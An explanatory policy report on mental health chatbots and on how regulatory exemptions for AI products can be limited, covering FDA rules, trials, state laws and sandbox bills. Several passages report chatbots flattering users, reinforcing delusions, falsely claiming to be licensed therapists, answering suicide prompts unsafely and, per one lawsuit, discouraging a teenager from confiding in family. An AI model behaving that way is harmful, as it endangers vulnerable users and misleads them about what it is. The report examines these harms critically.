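In Utah's prescription pilots, doctors at first check every renewal before it takes effect, but most people who tell a chatbot they are depressed have nobody checking its reply. In 2025, almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit office.

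People use several kinds of chatbot for mental health support. Purpose-built therapy chatbots deliver psychological techniques such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on any topic. Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Most trials have tested purpose-built products, while the best-known lawsuits over deaths concern general-purpose and companion chatbots.

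### The wellness exemption

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the FDA can require evidence before it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* guidance (2026), staff also don't intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even to work out whether they are devices.

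Whether anyone reviews a product therefore depends largely on what the company says it is for. Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot. One advertises it as a way to manage stress, which is an acceptable wellness claim under the guidance. The other says it helps treat an anxiety disorder, which is not an acceptable wellness claim, so that company may need FDA authorisation, even though users of the two products could be equally ill and receive identical replies. Some wellness claims can mention illness. For example, an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise can claim that this "may help living well with anxiety".

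The product must also be low risk. The guidance excludes anything that pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or, like a laser, could endanger people without specific controls. A regulator could argue that a chatbot talking to a suicidal person belongs in the last group. But *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker from an app maker, points out that the guidance never mentions AI. The FDA also warns that coverage by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

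General-purpose chatbots usually make no mental health claim at all, so their makers have even less reason to seek review.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a disagreement between speakers at a public meeting in November 2025 about whether this line protects people. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that such products are low risk and that existing rules already cover the main dangers. Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research non-profit, replied that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, and that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning.

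Zuckerman's objection is hard to answer with a rule based on stated purpose, because a company can describe its chatbot accurately when someone downloads it, and that person may still be in danger when they talk to it a month later.

### What the FDA has decided

The FDA called that meeting to ask outside experts how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health, which generate replies instead of selecting them from a script. The chair excluded widely available general-purpose tools from the discussion, so the committee did not assess the products that many distressed people already use.

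Its members first considered a chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to an adult with major depression who wasn't in therapy. They thought it could widen access and shorten waits, but feared it would miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice. They wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list, and to report how often it missed a safety problem. Clinicians would oversee the initial testing.

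Members saw much more risk in selling the same product without a prescription, and would consider it only for people with mild depression and a confirmed diagnosis. A chatbot that also made the diagnosis would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which members said current systems couldn't do reliably. They were strongly uncomfortable with unsupervised use by anyone aged 21 or under. They also worried that underserved patients would get chatbots while everyone else got human care.

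A year later, the FDA still had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Moen counted 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September 2026, and none used generative AI to treat a mental health condition. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally, which asks for comments and sets no rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments.

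The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The approach would treat the two identical chatbots above more consistently, provided the FDA also applied it to wellness products.

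The agency has said it won't enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, for a few companies in a pilot called TEMPO. It did the same for psychiatric apps during the pandemic, but this time it chooses the companies individually. They must collect data on how patients fare, and may offer their devices only within a new Medicare payment programme. The pilot will take up to ten manufacturers in behavioural health, and patients must give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

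MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had admitted two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, to its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices. Limbic's service, Unpacked, delivers CBT through phone calls with an AI voice, while SonderMind's app supplements therapy or medication. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the pilot's devices work. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, therefore goes too far in taking admission to mean that the agency found the clinical evidence sufficient.

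### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built. The first versions, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or useless replies. The team then wrote its own training conversations, based on cognitive behavioral therapy, and had experts review them.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for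 another four.

| Symptoms | Average fall after four weeks, Therabot | Average fall, waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.3 points | 0.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Concerns about weight | 9.8 points | 1.7 points | 8.2 points |

Each row uses a different scale, so the rows can't be compared with one another. The depression scale runs from 0 to 27.

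News coverage often gave a different figure, a 51% average fall in depression symptoms among Therabot users. That figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because people often improve without treatment. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so more than half of the improvement might have happened anyway. The rest is still a substantial benefit for software that costs little to run. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing and some may put off looking for other help.

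Staff also watched the conversations in near real time. Software flagged signs of a crisis, but Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, told the FDA's committee that humans reviewed every message and assessed a user's risk when necessary. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable Therabot response, such as medical advice.

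At the same rates, a chatbot with 100,000 users would need staff to step in about 14,000 times over safety and 12,000 times to correct the chatbot. The numbers could be higher or lower, since ordinary users differ from trial volunteers. Without staff, these users would have only the chatbot's responses.

The trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that participants in the eating disorder group were at risk but had no established disorder. These limits were sensible for a first trial, but they mean the trial provides very little evidence about the people whom a bad reply could hurt most.

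The older evidence is similar. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial it covers, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who received only information, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the two groups.

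### New trials in 2026

Limbic's main study, published in Nature Medicine in March 2026, used a harder comparison than a waiting list. According to Innolitics, the study randomly assigned 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to one therapy-style session with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary large language model, or the same kind of model inside Limbic's system, which checks each message and draft reply. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session.

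Limbic's system scored 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' skill, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary models, and scored higher than the human therapists. This is strong evidence that an AI system can conduct a competent session. The study did not measure whether symptoms improved, and a single session can't show what happens over weeks of treatment. None of the volunteers had reported being at risk of self-harm.

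Limbic's researchers also tested the part of the system that detects dangerous messages on a set of 2,626 messages. It scored 0.69 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of dangerous messages it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, it would miss about 31 of every 100 dangerous messages. It could miss far fewer if Limbic had set it to raise more false alarms, so the F1 score alone can't show whether it is safe. The FDA's advisers had asked for the rate of missed safety problems for this reason.

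Unpacked has other protections. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, clinicians receive safety alerts in real time, review each session, and can take over. A clinician might notice a danger the software missed, though perhaps only after the call. Under Utah's draft law, checking an output after the patient has received it would not count as meaningful review.

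Unpacked isn't open to patients with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, or to frail patients over 80. SonderMind's app excludes people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. The pilot may produce good evidence about depression and anxiety in lower-risk patients under supervision, but it will provide much less evidence about an unsupervised chatbot that anyone can use at any hour.

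Few trials have compared a therapy chatbot with the general-purpose chatbot that someone might use instead. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial, a pilot that randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. About 60 people per group is enough to detect a moderate difference in symptoms but far too few to detect rare harm.

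### What happens in ordinary use

General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with their users, which can be dangerous when a user holds a false or hopeless belief. At the FDA meeting, researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and respond unsafely to prompts about suicide. They also said many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists.

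Audits that send chatbots invented messages are more precise, though developers replace models faster than researchers can publish. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated the risk of answering each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but they responded inconsistently to the intermediate-risk ones. A single question is also an easier test than a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

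In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people a week. A general-purpose chatbot therefore regularly talks to people whom the therapy trials turned away. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of these users suicidal, because many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot.

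OpenAI also reported that its latest model at the time behaved as the company wanted in 91% of test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the 9% failure rate is not an estimate of the rate in real conversations. Since OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, an outside audit would be more convincing. GAO reports that developers added safeguards after cases that linked chatbots to self-harm, and that experts doubt whether some of these safeguards work.

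Several families have sued over deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that its chatbots had made him emotionally dependent and had failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give a harmful reply in the next.

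Chat records can show what a chatbot said to someone before they died, which is more than Indian investigators had when they examined suicides among microfinance borrowers, but not whether the person would have lived without the chatbot or how often such conversations happen. They also leave out people a chatbot persuaded to get help, since those people have no reason to sue.

### The access argument

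The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available mental health provider, Jacobson said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that nearly 58 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness.

People who lack care may also gain the most from software. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, told the FDA's committee that digital tools showed the greatest benefit among people receiving no other treatment. Design also affects who can use these tools. People without a smartphone can call Unpacked from a landline, and Limbic waives the usual patient charge, which helps people with little money, but the service is available only in English.

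Strict rules can also remove a tested product while leaving untested ones in place. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The app's former users could still use general-purpose chatbots, which had not met those requirements either.

Participants in the Therabot trial received a chatbot and a team of people who read its messages. The trial can't separate the effects of the two, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot could safely be released without supervision. The staff stepped in only 28 times and may have had little effect on average symptoms, but even one of those contacts could have prevented a death. A trial of 210 people can detect an average benefit but would probably miss rare, severe harms.

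A chatbot can also change after its trial. A trial with about 700 women found that Tessa, a scripted chatbot, reduced concerns about weight and body shape. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, later offered Tessa to the public. In 2023 users reported that it gave them advice on dieting and losing weight, which can be harmful to someone with an eating disorder, and the charity took it down. By then, the company that ran Tessa had added generative AI to the scripted chatbot tested in the trial.

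Therabot's developers don't treat their result as grounds for releasing it without supervision. Jacobson wants human oversight, crisis procedures and continued monitoring, and Dartmouth said in its announcement that critical work remains before generative AI can treat patients. But Jacobson warned the FDA against allowing therapy chatbots only on prescription, because so many people already use unregulated ones.

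The best argument for an exemption is that a purpose-built chatbot, even unsupervised, might be safer than the companion chatbot someone would otherwise confide in. The Therabot trial can't confirm this because it compared Therabot with a waiting list rather than another chatbot. A company making this argument would need a larger trial comparing its chatbot with the general-purpose chatbots people use now. Safety staff would have to step in only in emergencies and record each time they did.

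### Illinois, Utah and ElizaChat

American states have responded faster than the FDA. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, found that six states had laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots by October 2026. About eleven other laws require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users in crisis to help. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists seven states with bans. The two lists differ partly because Utah regulates these chatbots without banning them.

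Illinois passed one of the strictest laws on AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and a company that offers it through AI alone can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The law doesn't cover self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy.

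The Illinois ban therefore appears to prohibit a service like Unpacked, in which clinicians supervise an AI that talks to the patient. Someone there could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't sell as therapy. The ban protects people from products that pose as therapists, but it could push some people from a supervised chatbot to an unsupervised one.

Utah's H.B. 452, which took effect in May 2025, lets mental health chatbots operate under conditions. The chatbots must tell users they are AI before the first conversation, after a week without use, and whenever a user asks. Companies generally may not sell or share users' input or identifiable health information, and the law restricts advertising within the conversation. The law covers a chatbot if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, even if the company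 never says so. This closes part of the gap left by the FDA's wellness policy.

Utah's privacy rule is probably more reliable than its disclosure rule, because its protection doesn't depend on how users react. Tom Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, argued that reminders alone can't stop people from trusting a machine too much, and that regulators may have to limit what the machine is allowed to do. Neither of Utah's rules requires a human to watch for signs that a user is in danger.

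Utah had already signed its first regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers. The agreement lets officials watch one product closely. But the FDA's advisers wanted large trials with young people and continuous oversight by clinicians before doctors prescribed them such a product, and the agreement does not replace those trials. School may also be the only place some teenagers can get help, which makes it harder for them to turn the app down.

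None of the state laws on Moen's list had been in force for 18 months by October 2026, and their effects on users remain largely unmeasured. Researchers could treat Illinois's ban as a natural experiment, comparing changes in treatment and self-harm there with changes in similar states that have no ban. They would also need to ask people which chatbots they use, because those who stop using therapy apps may have moved to companion chatbots.

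## How an exemption can be limited

Illinois banned AI therapy, while Utah allowed mental health chatbots under conditions. Governments that relax a safeguard usually attach conditions too. They can limit which rule and product the exemption covers, how many people it exposes to risk, and how long it lasts, and they can specify who pays when something goes wrong. Some of these conditions have been used long enough to produce decades of results, while others are supported only by a plausible argument.

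### Naming the rule and the product

An exemption for one rule and one product leaves every other protection in place. Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that would let the White House science office waive federal rules for AI products, would have applicants list each rule they want waived and explain why they need relief from it. Texas already has a sandbox law, the *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (Texas Legislature, 2025), which lets companies test AI systems without a state licence. The Texas statute doesn't require applicants to name the rules they want waived, though the department that writes the application form could ask for them.

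The argument for naming the rule in an exemption rests mostly on reasoning. There is more evidence that naming the product constrains a company, because Upstart gave up its no-action letter so it could change its model without waiting for a review. Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot, gave harmful dieting advice after its operator added generative AI, which shows the danger of skipping such a review. An AI exemption should therefore cover a specific version. But if every small fix needs approval, a company may put off fixes that would make the product safer, so the agreement has to define which changes need approval.

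### Capping the money at risk

Banks must check who their customers are, mainly to stop criminals from moving money under false names. Many poor people have no passport or proof of address, so the check keeps them from opening accounts. Several countries have relaxed it for accounts that can hold only a little money.

South Africa's version, Exemption 17, let banks skip the proof of address if an account held no more than 25,000 rand (about $4,000 at the time) and paid out no more than 5,000 rand a day. The large banks used it for Mzansi, a basic account they launched in 2004. By the end of 2008 they had opened about six million Mzansi accounts, though many customers had stopped using theirs.

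India went further in 2010. People could open a "small account" with only a photograph and a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank official, under these limits:

- The balance could not exceed 50,000 rupees (about $1,100).
- Deposits could not exceed 100,000 rupees a year.
- Withdrawals and transfers could not exceed 10,000 rupees a month.
- The account could not receive money from abroad until the holder had proved their identity.
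- The account lasted 12 months, with another 12 if the holder could show that they had applied for an official identity document.

The caps address the risk created by the missing identity check, because someone who wanted to launder 10 million rupees in a year would need at least 100 small accounts. A bank that suspected a crime also had to identify the customer fully.

But a cap on each account does little if one person can control many. In November 2016 the Indian government suddenly withdrew the banknotes that made up most of the country's cash. Deposits in accounts from its basic banking programme, many held by poor people, rose by more than half in about a month. Officials suspected that people were depositing undeclared cash in other people's accounts. The Reserve Bank of India limited withdrawals from the programme's accounts to 10,000 rupees a month, and to less for customers with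 incomplete identity checks. It said it wanted to protect rural customers from money launderers, but honest customers also lost access to some of their own money.

In 2013, Nigeria introduced bank accounts that people could open without an identity document. A decade later, its central bank required every account holder to supply a bank or national identity number and told banks to freeze the accounts of those who didn't. An exemption may become unnecessary once most people can pass the ordinary check, but ending it hurts the few who still can't.

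Low-balance accounts are good evidence that a capped exemption can operate on a large scale. The evidence is weaker on how many people the exemption brought into banking. India eventually had more than 500 million basic accounts, but by then many customers had a biometric identity number and didn't need the exemption. The evidence on safety is weakest, because nobody knows how much money laundering goes undetected.

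A cap on money limits only financial harm. A patient who paid $4 to renew a blood thinner can die if the renewal was a mistake. In health care, a cap on the number of users limits how many people the product can hurt, but not how badly it can hurt each one.

### Capping the number of patients

In 1990, Congress created the humanitarian device exemption, a medical exemption with a patient cap. Makers of high-risk medical devices normally have to show the FDA that a device is safe and effective, but a rare disease may have too few patients for a convincing trial. The exemption therefore removes the requirement to prove effectiveness. The maker must still show that the device poses no unreasonable risk, that its probable benefits outweigh its risks, and that patients have no comparable approved device.

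The exemption covers only conditions that affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year (4,000 until 2016). Except in emergencies, an ethics board or similar committee must approve the device's use at each hospital. The label must state that nobody has demonstrated the device's effectiveness. Companies generally can't sell these devices at a profit, with exceptions mainly for children's devices, so they have little reason to use the exemption as a cheap route to market.

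The programme has had clear successes. The Berlin Heart, a pump that keeps children alive while they wait for a transplant, received an exemption in 2011. In the study that supported the exemption, about nine in ten children survived to a transplant or recovered, although more than a quarter had a stroke. The FDA gave the pump full approval in 2017.

The Wingspan stent, which props open narrowed arteries in the brain, had a worse record. The FDA granted its exemption in 2005 after a study of 45 patients, in which about 4.5% had a stroke or died within 30 days. With so few patients, the true rate could have been as high as about 15%. A later government-funded trial, SAMMPRIS, randomly assigned patients to drug treatment with or without the stent. It stopped enrolling in 2011, after 451 of a planned 764 patients, because 14.7% of those with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared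 with 5.8% of those on drugs alone.

SAMMPRIS may overstate the risk for the approved group because it included people the exemption didn't cover, such as those who hadn't first tried drug treatment. The FDA narrowed the approved use in 2012 and required another study. Among 152 carefully selected patients in that study, 2.6% had a stroke or died within three days of the procedure. The stent may be reasonably safe for a small group, but it took more than a decade to identify that group.

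The patient cap limited how many people received the stent while its risks were uncertain, and the hospital committees could refuse it. Neither safeguard revealed the problem, which was found in a trial with a comparison group.

The exemption can also discourage such trials. In 2009 the FDA used it for a brain implant for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The physician Joseph Fins and several colleagues objected in 2011 that this bypassed trials that researchers could have run. Their criticism applies more strongly to most AI services. The justification for the device exemption is that too few patients exist to test the product. Millions of people renew prescriptions or feel depressed, so a company that wants to serve them can't argue that a trial is impossible.

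### Excluding people and uses

Officials can also keep an exempt product away from the people it could hurt most. Utah's AI pilots exclude controlled substances, and the newer ones also exclude patients with warning signs such as suicidal thoughts. These exclusions make sense for known dangers, but no study has measured how much harm they prevent.

An exclusion works only if the system can identify the people it is meant to exclude. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have a condition that makes a drug dangerous, and 10 of them don't know it. A questionnaire can screen out at most 40. Requiring a blood test might screen out nearly all 50, but it would also turn away healthy people who can't easily get one. Excluded patients still need care, so officials should pair an exclusion with a referral the patient can afford and reach.

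### Setting an end date

Without an end date, a temporary exemption can become the normal rule, as it did for Canada's crypto trading platforms. An end date may not prevent this if it can be extended. Under the SANDBOX Act, a waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals of two years each. The White House science director would have to grant each renewal unless relevant circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement and couldn't fix the breach. A company could therefore operate under a waiver for ten years without showing that the waiver had helped anyone. The Texas law limits a test to 36 months, but the department can extend it for "good cause", with no maximum.

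Another part of the *Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress), a large cryptocurrency bill, is more demanding. It would set up a small sandbox for firms overseen by the federal securities and commodities regulators. A firm would have to state at the start how it planned to leave the sandbox, for example by registering normally, and report its progress every six months. It could stay for two years, and a third year only if it was making progress and needed the time.

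Ending an exemption suddenly can hurt people who have come to rely on it, just as the collapse of lending after Andhra Pradesh's ordinance hurt borrowers. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company that stopped early would have to report 30 days beforehand what it had done to protect consumers from the withdrawal. An AI prescription service, for example, could give each patient a final supply of medication and enough time to find a doctor.

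### What a clean pilot can show

Staged release limits early harm by starting with few users or close supervision. The decision to add users or loosen supervision then depends on early results, but small pilots are a poor guide to whether a product is ready.

If an AI system makes serious errors at a true rate *p*, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers usually rule out any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. After *n* cases without a serious error, the highest rate not ruled out is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

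| Cases without a serious error | Highest true rate still plausible | Errors at that rate in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the pilot can't show that. If one renewal in 200 contained a serious error, there would still be a 29% chance that none of the 250 cases had one.

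Doctronic must pass 250 reviews in each group of drugs. If reviewers found no errors in nine groups, the 2,250 cases would be enough to rule out an overall error rate above about 0.13%. But if nearly all the danger lay in blood thinners, only the 250 blood thinner cases would be informative, and they could only rule out an error rate above 1.2% for those drugs.

Pass marks have the same weakness. Legion Health's AI must agree with doctors in more than 98% of its first 250 cases, so it could disagree in four and still pass. Its true rate of disagreement could still be about 3.6%.

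These calculations also assume that reviewers notice every error. If doctors catch only half, finding no errors in 250 reviews is compatible with a true error rate of 2.4%. The reviewed cases must also resemble later ones, which they won't if the company starts with easy patients or changes the model afterwards.

Ruling out a serious error rate as high as one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 cases without a serious error. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals between January and September 2026. At that pace, reaching 30,000 would take nearly 40 years.

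Officials therefore can't wait for a small pilot to rule out rare harm. They can learn faster by testing the system on invented patients with hidden dangers, such as a recent ulcer or a second prescription that interacts with the first. Several thousand tests might take only days. The tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought of, so the state would still need to follow real patients after the launch.

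The SANDBOX Act could give too much weight to pilots without incidents. Each year the science director would recommend that Congress amend or repeal rules that companies had operated safely without, and Congress would consider the list under a faster procedure. If a rule prevents one death in 10,000 cases, 2,000 cases without it could easily pass with no additional deaths, and the rule could look useless.

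### Independent measurement

Some of the best evidence supports measurement by outsiders. Upstart's monitor found an approval gap for Black applicants that the company's headline figures hadn't shown, and in Malawi academic researchers found undisclosed late fees in Airtel's loan records. Both companies first had to give the outsiders access to their data.

The newer sandbox laws rely mainly on companies to report on themselves. In Texas, a company must send the state a quarterly report with its performance figures, an update on how it is reducing risks, and user feedback. The statute doesn't expressly require it to count injuries or financial losses. The SANDBOX Act would require more, including the number of consumers, any adverse incident, and what the company did to repair the harm. It would also require notice within 72 hours of an incident, although companies would not report injuries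 they don't know about.

An exemption could instead require a company to give an independent evaluator a random sample of cases and enough information to follow up with the users. The evaluator would ideally collect the same data from people using the ordinary service. The company could pay for the evaluation, as long as the regulator chose the evaluator.

### Consent and a way out

Consent is meant to prevent a company from experimenting on people who don't know they are taking part. The SANDBOX Act would make companies disclose that a product is being tested, may not work as intended and may carry certain risks. But they could post this on a public website, which many users would never visit.

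A clearer notice might still not change what people do. The phone lesson in Malawi taught customers about loan fees and led them to borrow slightly more. People have a right to know about a test, but the evidence that knowing protects them is weak.

The right to refuse or cancel a service is more useful when people have a practical alternative. A patient who can see a doctor the same week can choose to refuse an AI prescription renewal, but one with no doctor nearby must accept it or go without. A borrower who can cancel a loan the next day may still lose a large processing fee. An exemption could therefore require the company to offer a human alternative at no extra cost, though this might make some cheap services too expensive to run.

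### Liability, insurance and compensation

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and injured users don't bear the whole loss. Insurance helps ensure that the company can pay. It can also discourage risky companies from applying for an exemption, since an insurer may charge them more or refuse to cover them. These claims rest mostly on reasoning, because researchers haven't compared insured and uninsured AI exemptions.

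The SANDBOX Act would preserve consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages, but it would not require insurance. A start-up with ten employees could owe a patient $2 million and have almost nothing to pay with. The Texas law requires neither insurance nor a compensation fund. Utah requires health care companies to carry insurance or show that they can pay, which protects consumers better if the company's terms don't block the claim.

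The right to sue also does little for people who lose small amounts. Nobody hires a lawyer over a hidden charge of 14 cents, even if a company takes it from a million people. Automatic refunds would work better because the company already knows whom it charged, but they don't work for a wrong diagnosis, which someone has to discover first.

### Rules for stopping

Officials who have promoted a pilot may be slow to end it, so it helps to decide in advance what will stop it. Medical trials have used such stopping rules for decades. SAMMPRIS, a stent trial, shows their value, because the investigators stopped giving new patients the stent after enrolling fewer than two-thirds of the planned patients.

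Suppose a regulator tolerates one serious error in 1,000 cases and stops any pilot that has three in its first 500. The rule would stop a product at the tolerated rate by chance about 1.4% of the time. It would stop a product that fails once in 100 cases about 88% of the time, but one that fails once in 200 less than half the time, so it detects very bad products more reliably than moderately bad ones.

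Regulators must also be able to end an exemption quickly. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company that broke its agreement would get at least 30 days to fix the problem before the director could revoke its waiver. If a product seriously harmed one new user in 500 and gained 1,000 users a day, about 60 more people would be seriously harmed in that time. Utah's agreements protect patients better because they let the state withdraw at any time, although a company may hesitate to invest in a service that officials can close so quickly.

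### Duties that no agency can waive

Some protections can stay in force whatever else an agency relaxes. They prevent an exemption from becoming permission to defraud or exploit people, and they can protect users where no specific rule applies, as Nigeria's privacy law did.

Texas doesn't allow waivers of certain duties in its AI law, including bans on building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. The discrimination ban requires intent, and a worse outcome for one group isn't enough to prove intent. A gap like the one in Upstart's approvals therefore probably wouldn't violate the ban.

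The lists also tend to preserve duties against deliberate wrongdoing, but many harms in lending and health care come from carelessness. For an AI health service, a stronger list might require the service to keep records that patients can obtain, pass emergencies to a human and never limit its liability for injury, though so far only reasoning supports that list.

### The main laws compared

In Congress, the most developed proposal for lending is H.R. 4801, a bipartisan House bill from French Hill and Ritchie Torres. It would have financial regulators set up "AI innovation labs", where banks, lenders and investment firms could test AI products while following an alternative to a rule they want waived. A Senate version, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), sets out the original design. Senators later put a similar plan into section 10509 of the July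 2026 text of the CLARITY Act.

| Law or programme | Time limit | Cap on users or money | Who can stop a test | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas sandbox | 36 months, extendable for good cause | None in the statute | Agencies can recommend removal to the department in charge | Listed duties, including the ban on intentional discrimination |
| SANDBOX Act | 2 years, up to 10 with renewals | None | White House science director, after time to correct a breach | Consumers' existing rights to sue for damages |
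| H.R. 4801 and CLARITY section 10509 | At least 1 year, no maximum | Company proposes limits, and the agency may add others | A court, at an agency's request; the House bill adds limited agency orders | Enforcement against fraud and unsafe practices |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Depends on the project, extendable | Set for each project | National authorities | Liability for damage to other people |
| Utah AI agreements | 12 months, with limited extensions | Set in each contract | The state or the company, at any time | Federal law and patients' right to sue |

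Only the Texas, EU and Utah provisions are law. The House committee sent an amended *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to the full House on 24 June 2026. Cruz's bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*.

The CLARITY Act got further before stalling in the Senate. Senate Republicans released a revised 630-page text in September, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). Five days later, a motion to take up the bill failed 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) describes opposition from Democrats and a handful of Republicans. In mid-November, Daodu (2026) was still asking in *Will the CLARITY Act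 Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* whether the bill could pass before January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must start again.

The CLARITY Act's two sandboxes have oddly different limits. The one for securities and commodities firms has ceilings on activities, a maximum term of three years and a requirement to publish each firm's application, except for confidential parts. The other, made up of AI labs, could cover loans to people with little money but has no fixed ceiling or maximum term.

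### The EU's public-interest rule

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. In a sandbox, a company tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the national authority. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't face fines for breaking the act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. The authority can suspend the test if the company can't adequately reduce a significant risk.

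The act also has an exemption based explicitly on public benefit. Suppose a developer wants to build a cancer-detection system using scans that a hospital collected to treat its patients. EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose, but Article 59 of the AI Act permits such reuse inside a sandbox if the system serves a substantial public interest in a listed field, such as health, the environment, transport safety or public services.

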